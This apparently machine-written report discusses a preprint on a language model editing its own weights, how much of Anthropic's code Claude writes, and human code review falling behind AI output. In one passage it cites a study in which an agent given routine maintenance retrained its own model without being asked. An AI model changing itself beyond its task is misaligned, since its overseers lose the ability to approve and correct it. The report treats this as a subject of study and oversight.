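standard error = √( sum of (d − average)² / (m(m − 1)) )

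If a model answers each of four problems twice before an edit and twice after it, the number of correct answers per problem might go from 0 to 2, 1 to 1, 2 to 1 and 0 to 1. The values of d are then 1, 0, −0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.32, so the gain could easily be luck.

In the main sessions, the researchers' software also tests the chosen edit once on reserved problems that the model can't read or use for anything else. As in a sealed audit, the evidence comes from outside the model's control, but here the model then decides whether to submit the edit or withdraw it.

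### What the edits achieved

In eight such sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 held-out problems. Each version of the model answered every problem eight times, so this is about 260 more correct answers out of 3,920. Another gained 4.0 points. The third gained only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the newspaper's automated newsroom.

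The model may have improved more at finishing its answers than at mathematics. An answer counts as wrong if the model is still thinking when it reaches the limit of 16,384 tokens. The original model sometimes gets stuck, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. After the best edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens. An earlier experiment suggests the same explanation. The Rio Times reports that GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model, edited a small one and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by fixing its repetition, but couldn't improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

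Fan and colleagues write that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions. Each submitted edit replaced the one before it, but every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. Three edits of different quality from unrelated sessions would come in rising order by chance one time in six. The update rule didn't improve either, because the original model did the editing every time. Nobody has yet shown that an edited model is better at editing itself. By 26 November 2026, The Rio Times had found no independent replication of the results.

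Smaller versions of the model did badly with the same tools. The 2-billion-weight version never made an edit, and most of its code failed. The 4-billion version added random noise to its weights. After these edits it solved nothing in its own tests, but it withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on held-out problems from 47.5 per cent to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests couldn't have revealed any loss of accuracy.

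Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. This is plausible, but each smaller model had only one session on its own weights and one on a damaged copy. At the 16,384-token limit that all four sizes shared, the 27-billion-parameter version also withdrew its edit to its own weights. It succeeded in sessions with a 4,096-token limit, which left time for more tests.

### What the editing script leaves unknown

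The best edit adds 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a running summary of the text, and the bias helps set how quickly older parts of it fade. A reviewer could read the edit in a minute and confirm exactly which weights it affects. But no known calculation could predict the 6.6-point gain in maths from it, or its effect on anything else. A limit on weights does follow from Lion's code, which is also short, but that limit is a property of the numbers themselves. The edited model's behaviour depends on how all of its layers work together.

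An edit from an earlier session, without the test on reserved problems, shows the same gap. The model compared its hidden states in 20 answers that finished and 20 that ran out of tokens, and calculated the direction u from one average to the other. It then changed two matrices in layer 8 by the rule

W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW

This removes 5 per cent of W's output along u. If W's output was (4, 3) and u is (1, 0), the output is now (3.8, 3). This effect follows from the code, but only tests could distinguish this edit from similar ones the model had already tried in later layers for the same reason. One of those lost six correct answers and gained one, while the layer 8 edit gained 14 and lost four in its last test.

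The tests within the session gave a poor estimate of the edit's benefit. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points in those tests, which used the 4,096-token limit and problems the model had also used to find the edit. On the 490 held-out problems, with the longer limit, accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

Limiting the size of edits wouldn't make their effects predictable either. To prepare a separate experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with random noise and tested the model on 24 easy problems. The original model got 69.8 per cent of its answers right. The edited model got 70.8 per cent right when the noise was 20 times as large as the usual variation in the matrix, 66.7 per cent at 60 times, and none at 200 times.

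They then gave the undamaged model this broken copy to repair, and told it only that some values were corrupted. The model found a weight 1,397 times as large as the median in its matrix and capped the extreme values there. This was the damaged matrix, but the model also capped values in 19 healthy ones. The repaired copy solved 33.0 per cent of 200 held-out problems, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0 per cent, so the 19 unnecessary changes had lowered its score by 22 percentage points.

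The script listed all 20 matrices, but nothing in it showed that most of the changes did harm. The model's tests missed this because they compared the repair with a copy that solved nothing. Still, having the edit as code let the researchers separate its parts, measure each one, and undo the edit exactly.

The repair also affected tasks that were not tested in any session. It raised the copy's accuracy on six sets of image problems from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, although the model had developed the repair using only text. But an edit chosen for its maths results could just as well damage performance on other tasks without anyone noticing.

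Fan and colleagues want people to evaluate every self-made model for safety as well as performance, and to approve it before use. Their experiments measured accuracy and whether the model finished its answers, so an approver would need much broader tests. Approval also depends on someone knowing that the model has changed. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which an agent given routine software maintenance retrained the model it ran on, although nobody had asked it to. Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent may change a model and on how people evaluate and approve the result.

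### How much code Claude writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic's tracking could attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research doubted in 2025, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, that the share had reached 90 per cent, and Fortune (2026) quoted a company figure of 70 to 90 per cent in January. The difference in counting may explain some of this disagreement.

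Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public contains newer figures. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day from July to September as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define "contribution" and that Anthropic acknowledges outsiders haven't verified several of its operating metrics.

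In June, Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase for a typical engineer. The jump from eight to 45 in one quarter is hard to interpret, because a few very heavy users can raise an average without changing what is typical. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their value.

None of these shares measures how much of the code that trains new models comes from Claude, but one of the company's regular tests uses such code. Claude gets a program that trains a small model and has to make it run faster without failing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The results are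 only as reliable as the checks, because training code can contain an error and still produce a normal-looking loss curve.

### Faster research, by different measures

More code doesn't necessarily mean faster research. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a claim the company made in September.

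METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside estimate on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This suggests a larger effect than the July assessment does, but METR's data run to October and include models that Anthropic had not released.

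Employees who used the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This 12-fold estimate, the 45-fold increase in code and the 1.9-fold rate of progress have different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the extra output doesn't lead to better models. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the company's heavy redactions make the work harder to verify.

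### When reviewers can't keep up

If engineers spent a tenth of their time in 2024 reading each other's code, reading eight times as much code per engineer at the same speed would take 80 per cent of their time. Reading 45 times as much would take four and a half times their working hours, so they would have to read much faster or leave most of the code to automated reviewers.

Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. It describes these bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in their own code, so the estimate doesn't show how well Claude finds errors in code that Claude wrote.

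People also limit the speed of other parts of the work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Some of those sessions may have been left open, so removing the wait wouldn't necessarily make work five times faster.

The most detailed evidence on review comes from outside the AI laboratories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can review before it is merged into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

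The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change in output among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If one developer's output rose by six pull requests a month while those colleagues' output rose by two, the researchers would attribute roughly four of the six to AI.

Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a smaller increase to AI, 46 per cent at the level of use reached by April. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The extra output doesn't seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

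The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Applying the human review shares to the growth in volume gives these rough numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

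| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were therefore commenting on more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many went through without any human review. After allowing for size, pull requests labelled as AI-authored also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month.

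### What merge and revert rates miss

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell gradually from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

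It is weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. A lenient reviewer can keep the merge rate high by approving bad code, and people reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. The study had no data on service failures, security holes or how hard the code would be to maintain, and he and his colleagues say they can't rule out such problems. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, so its experience may not match that of a laboratory that trains large models.

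The study shows that review capacity fell behind, but it didn't measure whether developers understood less of their code. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without a comment, or leave a comment without understanding much. Researchers could measure understanding by asking engineers to explain a sample of recent changes or predict what removing them would do, and repeating this as the share of AI-written code grows. The evidence from Anthropic is anecdotal. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".
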